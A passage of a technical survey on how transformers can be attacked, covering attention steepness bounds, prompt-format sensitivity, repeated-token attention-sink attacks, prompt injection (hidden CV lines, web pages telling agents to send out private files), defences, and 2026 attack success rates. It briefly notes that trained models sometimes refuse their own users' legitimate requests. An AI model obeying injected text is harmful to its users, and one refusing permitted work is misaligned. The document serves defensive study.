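for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$. If $K$ is 3, no change to the input moves the output by more than three times the size of the change. That is the global constant. The local constant at an input $x$ covers only very small changes around $x$, and it equals the largest factor by which the function's matrix of derivatives at $x$ can stretch a change. Some functions have a local constant everywhere but no global one. The exponential function keeps getting steeper, so it eventually exceeds any $K$.

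A small Lipschitz constant $K$ would protect a classifier against small input changes, however the attacker finds them. If the correct label scores $m$ points above its nearest rival, an input change of length $r$ can narrow that gap by at most $\sqrt2\,Kr$, so no change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2\,K)$ can alter the label.

### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

Convolutional and fully connected networks normally have a global constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and then applies a simple function that does not stretch differences, such as setting negative numbers to zero. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), proves that when one function follows another, the constant of the pair is at most the product of the two constants. Multiplying the matrices' stretching factors therefore gives an upper bound on the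 whole network's constant. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds this way in 2013.

An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, both computed from the input sequence, so the same change has a larger effect when the vectors are larger. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021; first released in 2020) proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant for this reason.

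Attention can respond sharply to its inputs even with only two tokens. Suppose the tokens have keys $c$ and $-c$, their values are the same two numbers, and a later position with query $q$ attends to both. The scores are $cq$ and $-cq$, which differ by $2cq$. As this difference rises from −2 to 2, the first token's attention weight rises from 0.12 to 0.88, and the output moves from $-0.76c$ to $0.76c$. With $c=1$, the query must change by 2 to produce this shift, and the output moves by 1.52. With $c=10$, the query must change by only 0.2, and the output moves by 15.2. Making the keys and values ten times larger therefore makes the response a hundred times steeper, and nothing in the attention formula limits $c$.

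The softmax alone is not steep. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues, who correct an earlier figure of 1. The steepness comes from the products that the softmax receives. In the proof by Kim and colleagues, one position's vector is zero, so all its scores are zero and it spreads its attention evenly over the $N$ tokens. If each token is a single number, the derivative of that position's output with respect to its own vector is

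$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac{1}{N},$$

where $a$ is the product of the learned query and key weights. The more widely the other tokens are spread, the faster a slight movement away from zero shifts attention to one side. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative.

Kim and colleagues also proposed replacing the dot product with L2 attention, which scores two positions by the negative squared distance between query and key. A token whose key is very far from the query then gets almost no weight, which offsets the token's size. L2 attention has a global constant if each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, although their upper bound still grows with sequence length. Large language models have kept the dot product.

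### How the response grows with length

Real transformers do not feed attention vectors of arbitrary size. Normalisation layers, the rescaling step mentioned earlier, bring every position's vector to a size that depends only on learned parameters. An attacker who controls the text therefore cannot make $c$ as large as they like. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what remains of the problem. For $n$ vectors no longer than $R$, they proved that

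$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. With $R$ fixed, the bound grows with the square root of the sequence length.

That growth can happen when one token draws nearly all the attention of many positions. If 100 positions copy a single token and someone changes that token, all 100 outputs change by the same amount. The combined change, measured as the length of one long vector, is √100 = 10 times the change to the token. The same arithmetic applies to image editors whose text and image tokens share attention. Some adversarial suffixes also appear to gain influence by drawing much of a model's attention.

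Castin and colleagues measured attention's local constants in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models with 12 layers each, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories. On this text, the local constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the passage length. It grew faster, with the square root of the length, on inputs constructed to be sensitive, in which one vector differed from a cluster of identical ones. For the BERT models, the constructed vectors had about the same magnitude as those from real text, so the faster growth came from their arrangement.

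Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply the constant by about 3 at the first rate and by 10 at the second. This extrapolation is uncertain because the measurements stop at 100 tokens and one model, the trained GPT-2, did not follow the pattern. Its constant sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer passages also had larger vectors after normalisation. Castin and colleagues also placed their constructed inputs directly at an attention layer as vectors, and did not look for text that would produce them.

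Some bounds look much worse than this. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) gives separate limits for changes to a position's own vector and for changes to its context, meaning the tokens it attends to. The first limit grows with the square of the vectors' size and the second grows exponentially. The second limit matters for security because hostile text usually sits in the context. However, Castin and colleagues found that inputs that produce such growth are around $e^{2\gamma R^2}$ tokens long, where $\gamma$ depends on the learned matrices. In BERT and GPT-2, $\gamma R^2$ is between about 100 and 1,000, so these inputs would be more than $10^{86}$ tokens long.

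### When attention is undecided

These bounds depend on the size of the vectors and the weights, but not on where the model is attending. In the example with two tokens, the response is steepest when the scores are equal and flattens as one token wins. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, turned this into a bound on the local constant:

$$\|J\|\le\|W^V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|M(p_i)\|\Big),\qquad M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

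Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives, $X$ holds the input vectors, $W^V$ is the value matrix, and $P$ holds the attention weights, with row $p_i$ for position $i$. The last factor measures how easily the weights shift. For two tokens with weights $p$ and $1-p$, it equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.50 for an even split, 0.21 for weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. When attention is spread evenly over $N$ tokens, the factor is $1/N$. Attention is therefore easiest to redirect when a position splits its weight about evenly between two tokens.

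Very concentrated attention has its own drawback, which appears in the term $\|P\|$. If every position attends to the same token, this term reaches $\sqrt N$ through the copying effect described above. The attention pattern is then hard to shift, but any change to that token reaches every position.

Yudin and colleagues used their result as a training penalty that pushes attention away from even splits between two tokens. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 13.1 to 18.9 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of standard attacks, accuracy at half that budget was only 3.6 percent with the penalty and 2.1 percent without it. The penalty also considerably lowered the local constant of the whole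 model. Making attention respond less sharply therefore helps but leaves most of the vulnerability in place, as one would expect if much of it lies in the weighted sums that transformers share with other networks.

### Transformers built to respond gently

A more radical remedy is to limit how sharply the whole model responds to its inputs. Residual connections make this difficult because they add each layer's update to the running vector. If an update equals the vector it is added to, the sum doubles any difference between two inputs. Twelve layers with two such updates each could multiply that difference by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

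Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the design to prevent this. They replaced each sum with a weighted average of the vector and the update, and divided attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. They also removed the normalisation layers and capped the stretching factor of every weight matrix after each training step. Their language models had 145 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives the share of next tokens each model predicted correctly and its largest internal value on a test batch.

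| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Next-token accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tight limit on weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limit | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limit | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model lost almost half its accuracy. Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

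The bound of $10^{264}$ combines the worst cases of all the layers, but the worst case for one layer is seldom the worst case for the next, so the bound does not show that the model is fragile. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the rule for composition gives an upper bound of 100. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The small internal values in the last row of the table suggest that the real model also operates far from the worst case.

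The bound does not show that the model is safe either, since it permits almost any change in the output. The exact constant would resolve this, but computing it is intractable even for ordinary fully connected networks of realistic size. Even a low bound has limits, because it restricts only the output change per unit of input change, and an attacker who swaps one word for another makes a large change to the embedding at that position.

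Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on two small fully connected image classifiers they had trained. Both were about 45 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes. This supports the idea that a low bound improves robustness in image classifiers, but they did not test whether a transformer with a low bound resists attacks on text.

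It is also unclear how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) designed an attention layer that cannot enlarge differences in a position's own vector, whatever the context. They proved that networks of such layers can approximate any function with the same property to any accuracy, but the result does not cover functions that respond more sharply. Adding "not" to an instruction should reverse the response, and a model that reacted only mildly to one short word would fail at this. Some sensitivity is probably necessary for understanding language, and the difficulty is keeping it for the words that matter while removing it for the rest.

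### Small changes to a prompt

Varying a prompt's wording and layout is a practical way to check whether models achieve this. One changed token can affect everything after it in two ways. First, the mask prevents it from affecting earlier positions, but every later position gives it some attention weight, and the altered vectors then influence further positions in the next layer. Second, it can change which tokens the model outputs. Suppose the two most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the program always picks the more likely one. A shift of 0.05 in the difference between their scores is enough to swap them, so the program appends a different token and the model continues from a different text.

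Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of prompt layout in 2023 using FormatSpread, a method that varies only spacing, capital letters and separators and calculates the gap between the best and worst results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that this gap reached 76 percentage points for some models. Paraphrasing has similar effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model differed by 45 points between its best and worst prompts.

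In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models several solved examples before each question and changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. A Llama model nearly nine times larger was no steadier, with a gap of 40 points on a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 29 for the 8B model.

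OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33.0 percent with "?". Its average over all 30 characters tested was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the worst character was an outlier. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow as more options are tried. That makes it a poor measure of what an ordinary user will experience, but a reasonable measure of what an attacker can find by trying many variants.

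The results also fit the idea that formatting affects where a model attends. In a task that involved looking up entries in a list of examples, Su and colleagues found that the separator characters with good results were also those with which the model attended more to the tokens needed for the answer. Naming the chosen separator in the prompt raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

Only part of a measured accuracy gap reflects a change in the model's answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks, using five kinds of formatting instructions and 140,000 generated answers. Much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the scoring program could extract an answer from the output. A model may give the right answer but be marked wrong because it wrote a sentence where the program expected a letter. This is still a failure for software that depends on the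 format, but it is less serious than a change in the answer itself. Sensitivity also differed sharply between the four models, which suggests that training has a large influence.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to connect such behaviour to the mathematics of steepness. They passed questions through 12 prompt templates with the same meaning, using 11 open models with at most 4 billion parameters. If $h$ is the vector at some layer and $p$ is the probability of the right next token, then for small differences

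$$|\Delta\log p|\lesssim\|\nabla_h\log p\|\cdot\|\Delta h\| .$$

Sensitivity depends on two factors, the local steepness of the remaining layers and the distance between the two prompts' vectors. Pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of an image classifier, but prompts with the same meaning moved apart in Llama 3.2 3B, from a distance near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell.

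The comparison with an image classifier is a little unfair. A classifier can discard everything except the class, but a language model has to keep track of the style and layout of the text it is continuing. The vectors inside a transformer also tend to grow as layers add to them, which increases the distances between prompts even when their relative positions stay the same. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did, which is a more telling result. Spelling mistakes moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this order to misspellings breaking words into different tokens.

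Larger and newer models are generally less sensitive, though the evidence for the very latest ones is thin. *Prompt Design at Scale* cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested 50 open models with templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators, and concluded that several factors affect how sensitive a model is. One is training on instructions, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that models trained this way still do worse on valid phrasings that their training did not include. The architecture lets every token influence all later ones, but how much a comma matters depends mostly on what the model has learned.

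### Attention sinks and repeated tokens

In many trained language models, one token near the start of the sequence, called an attention sink, receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The sink receives this excess weight while contributing little to the output, and models generate less fluent text without it.

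The bound by Yudin and colleagues partly explains why an attention sink might be useful, since attention firmly concentrated on one token is hard to shift. They caution that concentrated attention and sinks are not quite the same thing. A sink also depends on the model identifying the right token to serve as one, and that step can fail.

Models asked to repeat one word many times often stop and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to attention sinks. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that long repetitions could make ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour and reveal text memorised from its training data.

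Yona and colleagues examined how Llama 2 creates its attention sink. Heads in the first attention layer tend to make each token attend to other tokens rather than itself. The first token has no earlier tokens, so the mask forces it to attend to itself, which marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early layer detect this mark and add very large numbers to that position's vector, and later layers then attend to it strongly.

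A long run of identical tokens produces the same mark as a token at the start of the input. Suppose 10 ordinary tokens precede 1,000 copies of a word, and all receive equal scores. The ordinary tokens get 10/1,010 of the last copy's attention, or about 1 percent. Even if each scores 2 points higher than a copy, their share is only about 7 percent. The rest of the attention goes to copies of the same word, so the weighted average is almost what the word would produce alone at the start. Yona and colleagues proved that the two cases become indistinguishable as the run grows. The model then turns the copies into attention sinks, which draw attention away from the instruction.

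This failure is almost the opposite of excessive steepness. Castin and colleagues calculated a local Lipschitz constant of just 1 for a sequence of identical vectors when the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged. The model fails because attention averages away a difference it needs, between a word at the start of a text and the thousandth copy of that word, and a low Lipschitz constant would not prevent this.

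There is good causal evidence for the neurons' role. When Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero, the unusually large vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. The same kind of circuit appeared in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the number of repetitions needed varied widely. They also wrote a patch that holds the responsible neuron at an ordinary value everywhere except the first position. In the examples they show, the patched model kept repeating the word. Its scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points.

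A filter for repeated words would be simpler but less effective. Yona and colleagues found that sequences of different tokens also create false sinks if the tokens rely on the same first-layer head, though they did not measure how often this leads to a harmful output. The explanation is also incomplete. Some words never become sinks in Llama 2 however often they recur, the details of the first layer differ between models, and nobody has shown how a false sink leads to the release of memorised text.

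The neurons are a product of training, and a developer can patch them. Yudin and colleagues also cite recent designs without sinks that do better on most benchmarks. But the loss of information in long repetitions has been proven for masked transformers with softmax attention and any of the common ways of encoding position in queries and keys, whatever the neurons have learned. Yona and colleagues present their patch as more fundamental than a filter, but concede that it does not fully remove this vulnerability.

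## One stream of text for instructions and data (since 2022)

An ordinary sentence can also redirect a language model if it reads like an instruction and the software puts it in the model's input. In 2022, many applications built on language models joined the developer's instruction and the user's text into one input. For example, the developer wrote an instruction to translate the following text into French, the program added whatever the user had typed, and the model continued the combined text. If the user typed a new instruction instead of a text to translate, the model often followed the new instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection in a blog post of 12 September 2022, and the company Preamble described the same flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.

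At that stage the attacker was usually the person typing. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper on real applications by Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues, extended the attack to text that a model retrieves. In this variant, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and only has to write something the model will later process. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV instructing a recruiter's screening model to approve it. According to Ye and colleagues, researchers showed in 2025 that an emailed invitation could let an attacker locate someone, extract their data and turn on a boiler.

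### Why databases could solve the problem

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, which has troubled websites for nearly 30 years. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it between quotation marks. If the visitor enters the surname O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command, which causes an error. If an attacker puts a valid command after the mark instead, the database runs it.

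Parameterised queries remove the problem. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the surname separately. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats everything in the surname as data.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database handles instructions and data separately, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train models to prefer instructions, mark the data or try to detect injections, but all these methods try to add a distinction that the model itself does not make.

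Developers train chat models to respond differently to text under different role tags, and a model that predicts "only ever the next token" could in principle respect those tags perfectly. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't by itself prevent a model from separating instructions from data. But models lack an equivalent of the database's slot, which works for every possible surname, including those nobody has thought of.

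It is also unclear what such a slot should do. Let $s$ be the developer's instructions, $u$ the user's request, $d$ the text an agent has retrieved and $a$ its next action. Complete separation would require

$$P(a\mid s,u,d)=P(a\mid s,u,d')\quad\text{for all } d,d'.$$

A web page could not hijack an agent with this property, but the agent also could not choose the right link on the page, because that choice depends on the page's content. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a tool's documentation, which must change an agent's behaviour for the agent to use the tool properly. The paper compares injected text to code that a program loads while running, which is dangerous but sometimes necessary.

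Developers want models to take facts, but not goals, from retrieved text. That boundary depends on what the text means, so a rule about symbols cannot enforce it as one can in a database. A mask could enforce a stricter separation exactly, by blocking every attention path from the retrieved text to the positions where the model chooses an action. However, the model would then choose without using the retrieved facts, and ordinary chat models have no such mask.

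### Reading the role from inside the model

Developers mainly used role tags to deal with the mixing of sources. Before tags existed, people typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt to get a reply instead of a continuation. Developers replaced these labels with tags that users are not supposed to be able to type, but injections kept working. A model may register the source of a text correctly and follow its instructions anyway, or it may fail to register the source. Its outputs look the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined its internal states.

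Ye and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In real chats, text under a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on chats could learn the style and ignore the tag. To avoid this, they wrapped each passage of web text in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the tags' effect on the vectors. A linear probe typically takes the dot product of a token's vector with one learned direction per role, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. They trained one probe per layer and mostly reported results from the middle layers.

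The first test used a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, including the model's reasoning. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning tokens scored 85 percent on average for the reasoning role, compared with 3 percent for the user's tokens and 5 percent for the assistant's. When Ye and colleagues removed every tag, the reasoning tokens still scored 83 percent. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning tokens scored 85 percent for the reasoning role and 2 percent for the user role.

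The overlapping features described earlier could explain this, since a direction that picks up the tag may also overlap with the style of the text. During the probe's training, the style was the same for all five roles, so it could not help tell them apart. In the gardening conversation, the style evidently contributed enough to determine the probe's result without the tag. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same feature. In a footnote, they say more carefully that the two are the same up to overlapping projections, which is as much as a linear probe can establish.

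The first test covered only one conversation on one model, which is limited evidence. A larger version of the test used 200 real conversations and four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. It placed text written by users under a tool tag, as happens in an indirect injection. The text still scored 76 to 88 percent as user text and never more than 20 percent as tool output. The tags had some effect. In one model, switching from a user tag to a tool tag lowered the user score from 99.7 to 87.6 percent.

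The probe's score for the system role also falls steadily with distance from the start of the input, and inserting fresh system tags does not bring it back up. This may explain why Qin and colleagues found in 2024 that system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

These scores matter for security only if they are related to how models behave. In the main test of this, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but 212 templates presented it in different ways, some of which explicitly labelled its source. For each of 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues measured the average user score of the command's own tokens. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the attempts with the lowest scores and 70 percent of those with the highest.

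A template might raise both the user score and the success rate without the first causing the second, for instance by making the command more prominent. That explanation is less likely because the relationship held when Ye and colleagues compared only templates that claimed the same role. They also had causal evidence from a separate attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. Rewording the text to remove the imitated style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent. However, rewording changes more than the perceived role. A stricter experiment would keep the text fixed and shift the internal vectors along the probe's direction.

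Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, brought the work to security specialists' attention and quoted its claim that role tags were "a formatting trick that became the security architecture". The probes show this for open models of moderate size, but larger models may distinguish more clearly between tag and style.

### Training models to rank their sources

The probe results suggest that the weakness comes from training at least as much as from architecture. A probe could learn from identical passages only if their tags left a readable trace in the model's vectors, so a transformer can represent a text's source along with its content. In these models, however, style outweighs the tag. Ordinary training plausibly explains this. If user text always sounds like a user and carries a user tag, the model can rely on either clue and never trains on cases where they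 conflict.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to prioritize instructions according to the kind of message that contains them. They ranked the kinds of message and trained GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones and to answer as though conflicting ones were absent. The trained model resisted injections better, including some types left out of its training, and lost little of its general ability. The order of roles in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, described earlier, follows the same approach.

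Later studies found that the learned ranking was unreliable. Ye and colleagues recount that models often gave the same output when researchers moved an instruction from one role to another. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to separate roles can teach it a shortcut based on a text's position in the sequence. The model then does well on tests that keep the usual order, without having learned to use the tags.

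Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection. It might use the role tag to recognise that a command comes from a web page, which would work against any wording. Or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to send out a file of passwords, which fails when the attacker finds a new approach. They think current models mostly do the second. Their evidence includes 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which human attackers often reached success rates of 100 percent against models with nearly perfect scores on standard safety tests.

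The second kind of resistance also causes a model to sometimes refuse its own user, because it is trained to treat uploads as suspect but can't reliably identify who requested them. More training of this sort moves control from the person with authority to the model's judgement of what looks dangerous. That may be tolerable for password files, which users rarely ask an agent to send anywhere, but many harmful commands look exactly like routine ones.

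The rate at which injections succeed varies widely between models of broadly similar design, so training must account for much of it. But the architecture leaves all of these models without a guarantee that an injection will fail, because a model's tags are inputs to the same computation as the attacker's words, and training checks that computation only on the examples it includes. This weakness is not specific to attention. State-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, also take in instructions and data as one sequence.

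### Marking every token with its source

A role tag appears at the boundary of a message, and the model has to retain its meaning across what may be thousands of tokens. Several groups have instead encoded the source in the embedding of every token. The program that assembles the input adds this encoding according to where each piece came from, and the attacker's text cannot change it.

Instructional Segment Embedding, or ISE, from Wu and colleagues, does this by addition. If $E[x_i]$ is the usual embedding of token $x_i$ and $r_i$ is its role, the model receives

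$$e_i=E[x_i]+S[r_i],$$

where $S$ is a small learned table with one row per role. ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues published in 2025, uses a fixed rotation $R$ and learns no extra parameters:

$$e_i=\begin{cases}E[x_i] & \text{for instructions}\\ R\,E[x_i] & \text{for data.}\end{cases}$$

The rotation splits an embedding's numbers into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees. An embedding of (0.6, 0.2) becomes (−0.2, 0.6), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original, since their dot product is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0. The rotation also preserves the distances between data tokens, and so their relationships to one another. The same word has two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data.

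The two designs differ in how easily a network could learn to ignore the mark. Suppose the first matrix applied to the embeddings is $W$. With ISE, $W$ removes the mark if $W S[r]=0$ for every role, which constrains $W$ along only a few of the embedding space's thousands of directions. With ASIDE, $W$ would have to map every token and its rotated copy to the same result, so that $W(I-R)E[x]=0$ throughout the vocabulary. Because $I-R$ is invertible for a 90-degree rotation and a vocabulary's embeddings normally span the whole space, this requires $W=0$. The first step therefore cannot discard the distinction. Later, non-linear steps still can, and in any useful model they will to some extent, because a word in a retrieved document has to mean the same as that word in a request.

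Measuring success requires a definition of separation. In earlier work, Zverev and colleagues added a small extra task to a prompt, once among the instructions and once in the data, with an answer that is easy to detect in the output. The separation score is

$$\frac{\text{cases where the model does the task as an instruction but not as data}}{\text{cases where it does the task as an instruction}} .$$

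Suppose a model does the extra task in 80 of 100 cases when it appears among the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 when it appears in the data. The model leaves the task in the data undone in the other 20, so its score is 20/80, or 25 percent. A model that ignored its data altogether would score 100 percent, so the score means little without a separate test of usefulness.

Zverev and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned with ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than the same models with ordinary fine-tuning, without becoming less useful. The ASIDE models also did better on standard injection tests, without specific training to resist injections. Wu and colleagues reported that ISE also improved resistance and helped models follow ordinary instructions slightly better. A small change to the input layer produced gains that the same fine-tuning without it did not, which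 is fairly good evidence that part of the problem lies in how models receive information about a text's source.

A separation score is weaker evidence of security because it is an average over a fixed set of tasks, while an attacker looks for a case where separation fails and can keep changing the text until one turns up. With white-box access, an attacker can also calculate gradients through a rotated embedding as easily as through an ordinary one. The models that human attackers defeated in Nasr and colleagues' study had also done well on fixed tests. Ye and colleagues suggest applying role probes to such designs, which would show whether the mark still outweighs style deep inside the network.

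### Success rates in 2026

Developers now report the success rates of prompt injections in the system cards for new models, and the figures depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

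If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed well before the 200th. The lower figure implies that attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. The average success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular application. Graphical interfaces also let attackers hide instructions in images as well as text.

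Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so their success rate could be higher.

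Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, without the safeguards used in production. However, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting commands hidden in a web page therefore appears to be a separate skill from refusing a user's harmful requests.

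OpenAI has put much of its effort into automated attacks. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, so that developers can fix them before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra against such an attacker. On an internal test of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. It resisted 99.99 percent of direct attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions.

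These internal tests also use GPT-Red, so they partly measure resistance to a kind of attacker used in the model's training. Gray Swan's attacks come from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to inject instructions into agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe one of these contests. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were tested on 1,810 selected attacks from such contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

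If all attempts and scenarios were alike, 8.5 percent in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt. That is close to the internal result, which gives some confidence in the test, but the cumulative figure matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because each developer reported its own run, and the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

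OpenAI also gave its models a browsing task in which they could reach only a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's figure does not estimate how often it would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

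Training has clearly lowered the rates a great deal in a short time, but it has not provided the kind of assurance that a parameterised query gives. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Limits outside the model

Since the model may follow the wrong text, David C recommends treating it as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that outsiders can always misdirect, and using ordinary software to limit what it can do. One rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, so an agent that reads email from strangers gets no access to sensitive tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich went further with a design in which one model plans the steps from the user's request alone and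 a second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted material. Such software can block an action regardless of the injected text, which no amount of training can guarantee. It works less well where permissible and harmful actions look alike. A browser agent, for example, produces clicks and keystrokes, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that rules at that level are hard to write and break easily. Tight limits also prevent agents from doing some of the tasks people want them for. They cannot stop a hidden line in a CV from making a recruiter's model recommend the candidate, because the system is allowed to make recommendations.

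## Tokenizers and token embeddings (since 2023)

Developers build a language model's tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text, so the tokenizer's vocabulary can contain tokens the model almost never saw in training. Researchers call these glitch tokens because a model may misread them, change the subject or produce nonsense in response.

### How a token stays untrained

Byte-pair encoding gives a string its own token if the string is frequent enough in the tokenizer's data. If developers later leave the source of that string out of the model's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model learns nothing about it. Byte-pair encoding also leaves behind fragments such as "TheNitrome", which it had to build before it could build a token for the username "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer seldom uses the shorter token once the longer one exists.

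The embedding table cannot make up for the missing data, because each token has its own row. A model may have learned good embeddings for "fort" and "awesome", but these do not improve the row for the single token "fortawesome".

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens while clustering the token embeddings of GPT models. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, they kept finding the same few strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space). The embeddings of these strings were unusually close to the average of all 50,257 token embeddings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute".

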